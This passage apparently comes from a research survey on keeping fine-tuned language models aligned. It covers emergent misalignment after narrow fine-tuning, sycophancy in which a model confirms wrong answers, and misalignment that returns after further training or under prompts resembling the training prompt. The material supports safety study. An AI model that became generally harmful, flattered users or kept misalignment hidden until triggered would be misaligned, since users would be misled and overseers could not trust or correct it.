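A classifier trained on few examples would have fewer coincidences to learn if a handful of meaningful features could replace thousands of activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using 2 to 1,024 training examples. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear classifier to them.

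One study compared two toolkits. The first contained five ordinary methods that used the activations directly, and the second added the feature-based classifiers to those five. For each task, the study chose the best method in each toolkit on validation data and scored it on test data. Adding the feature-based classifiers did not improve the average test score at any training-set size, or when one class was rare.

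This restriction differs from SHIFT because the features were selected using the labels, without a person checking them. A spurious feature that separates the classes is therefore selected as easily as a core feature. In a task to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, one feature had an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts ended in a space more often. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find this cue with an ordinary classifier.

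They then used a language model to rank features by relevance, which partly tests whether a reader of the descriptions could choose well. For three tasks on which feature-based classifiers performed poorly on changed data, they kept only the top-ranked of eight features. AUC on the changed data rose by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of the tasks. For the third, they report an increase of 0.077 but interpret it as a loss. These gains were much smaller than the drop the change in data had caused, so spurious features were not the main problem.

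One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The top-ranked feature responded to mentions of living rooms, as its description said, and had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Someone reading the description would have kept this feature and had no reason to suspect that it worked mainly in English.

Descriptions can also be wrong. A feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". A person relying on that description would have discarded a core feature. Marks and colleagues reduced this risk by examining each feature themselves, but they had only 67 features to examine, and gender is an easy concept to recognise.

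### Limiting what fine-tuning changes

In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is another case of labels that fit two rules, because the medical examples fit both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful in general".

In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to use a small set of examples of good behaviour to prevent such effects. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to give harmful medical advice while remaining harmless on other subjects. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect the rest of its behaviour. Mixing these into the training data with enough weight to prevent the misalignment made the model worse at the trained task.

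All seven methods showed some trade-off between task performance and alignment. The best method penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the examples of good behaviour, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. This fairly simple penalty did better than more elaborate methods, such as removing the part of each training update that would affect those examples.

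In their second experiment, the model learned to find greatest common divisors, partly from conversations in which a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The user was always right, so "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user" both fitted every example. Training improved the model's arithmetic, including on a related operation absent from the training data. But the model also began to confirm wrong answers that it could otherwise correct, and this sycophancy extended to capital cities and medical advice.

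Examples of the model rejecting false claims about capitals did not protect it on greatest common divisor problems; only examples of those problems did. The results varied considerably between runs, but a toy experiment showed a similar pattern. A model had learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word, with perfect accuracy. After the researchers reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one trigger word from another category restored accuracy on that word and little else, while adding five words from one category also improved accuracy on some categories not in the added data.

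### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no examples of good behaviour. Researchers choose directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept and remove them throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one, each list of activations $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h .$$

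The method applies the same projection when computing weight updates, so training cannot use those directions to fit the examples. Like the relevance penalties for X-rays, it acts only during training.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several alternatives in nine experiments. Each training set combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one, the answers recommended dangerous sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming generally harmful. The alternatives included inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. The paper's own method trains a small add-on to produce the unwanted trait, attaches it while the model learns the task, and then discards it. Both methods reduce the training pressure on the model to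 learn the unwanted trait itself.

On average, the add-ons were better than concept ablation at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one, but the margins of error were wide, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. In three experiments with traits that a prompt could not produce, concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting, which was among the weakest methods. In the one experiment of these three that used a model without instruction training, concept ablation did not suppress sycophancy. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly usually kept less of the wanted one.

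The KL penalty did worst of the established methods in Riché and colleagues' experiments, although it had done best in Azarbal and colleagues'. The experiments' different aims probably explain much of this. Azarbal and colleagues wanted their medical model to change only on medical questions, so a penalty that limits other changes was suitable. Riché and colleagues wanted the good trait to spread to new situations without the bad one, and a general penalty on change restrains both.

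Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose features by experiment instead of by description. They compared an ordinary Llama model with a copy that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice, and listed the autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. They then tested each candidate, which passed only if pushing it one way made the ordinary model misaligned and pushing it the other way made the misaligned copy behave better. They selected 20 of the features that passed.

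During fine-tuning, a penalty discourages these 20 features from moving beyond their original activity in the harmful direction. For features that rise with misalignment, it is

$$\lambda \sum_k \max\!\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 ,$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activity in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its activity in the original. Features that fall with misalignment have the reverse penalty. All other features can change freely.

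Without the penalty, 40% of the finance model's answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21% with almost no increase in incoherent answers, and a very strong one cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad advice and for insecure code. Across six subjects, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 points and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. Penalising randomly chosen features, or those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all.

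The model was trained to give bad advice in one subject, so the penalty had to block a behaviour closely related to the one it was supposed to allow. That makes the small loss in performance impressive. But as in the medical experiment, the intended behaviour was narrow, so the test doesn't show whether useful skills would still spread to new subjects.

### Whether the removed behaviour comes back

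Removing a feature helps only if the network can't get the same information elsewhere. SHIFT's retraining step was a reasonable test of this, because gender still predicted every training label, so training still favoured using it. The classifier's reliance on gender stayed near zero. However, the retrained part was only a linear classifier, which could reweight the model's existing features but not build new ones.

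Fine-tuning changes the model itself and gives it more room to adapt. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training beyond one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. The penalty acted on the 20th of 32 layers, so later layers might have learned to work around it, but misalignment still returned when they froze those layers. They removed the misalignment by replacing the fine-tuned model's layer 20 activations with the original model's as each word was generated. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, in features that the penalty did not cover.

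A new search found more features at layer 20 that could control the behaviour. Blocking these together with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower during long training. A fixed list of forbidden features may therefore need checking and extending as training goes on. Similarly, removing the differences between clinics led the knee X-ray networks to use other patterns.

An unwanted trait can also remain in the model and appear only in certain contexts. After inoculation prompting, Riché and colleagues' models behaved well under ordinary instructions, but misalignment returned under instructions that resembled the training prompt, even one telling the model that it was not malicious. The simplest version of their add-on produced no new triggers of this kind in three experiments. One of the more elaborate versions kept more of the wanted trait but produced several. An automated search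 for harmful prompts found none that made the simplest version worse than the original model, though such a search can miss triggers.
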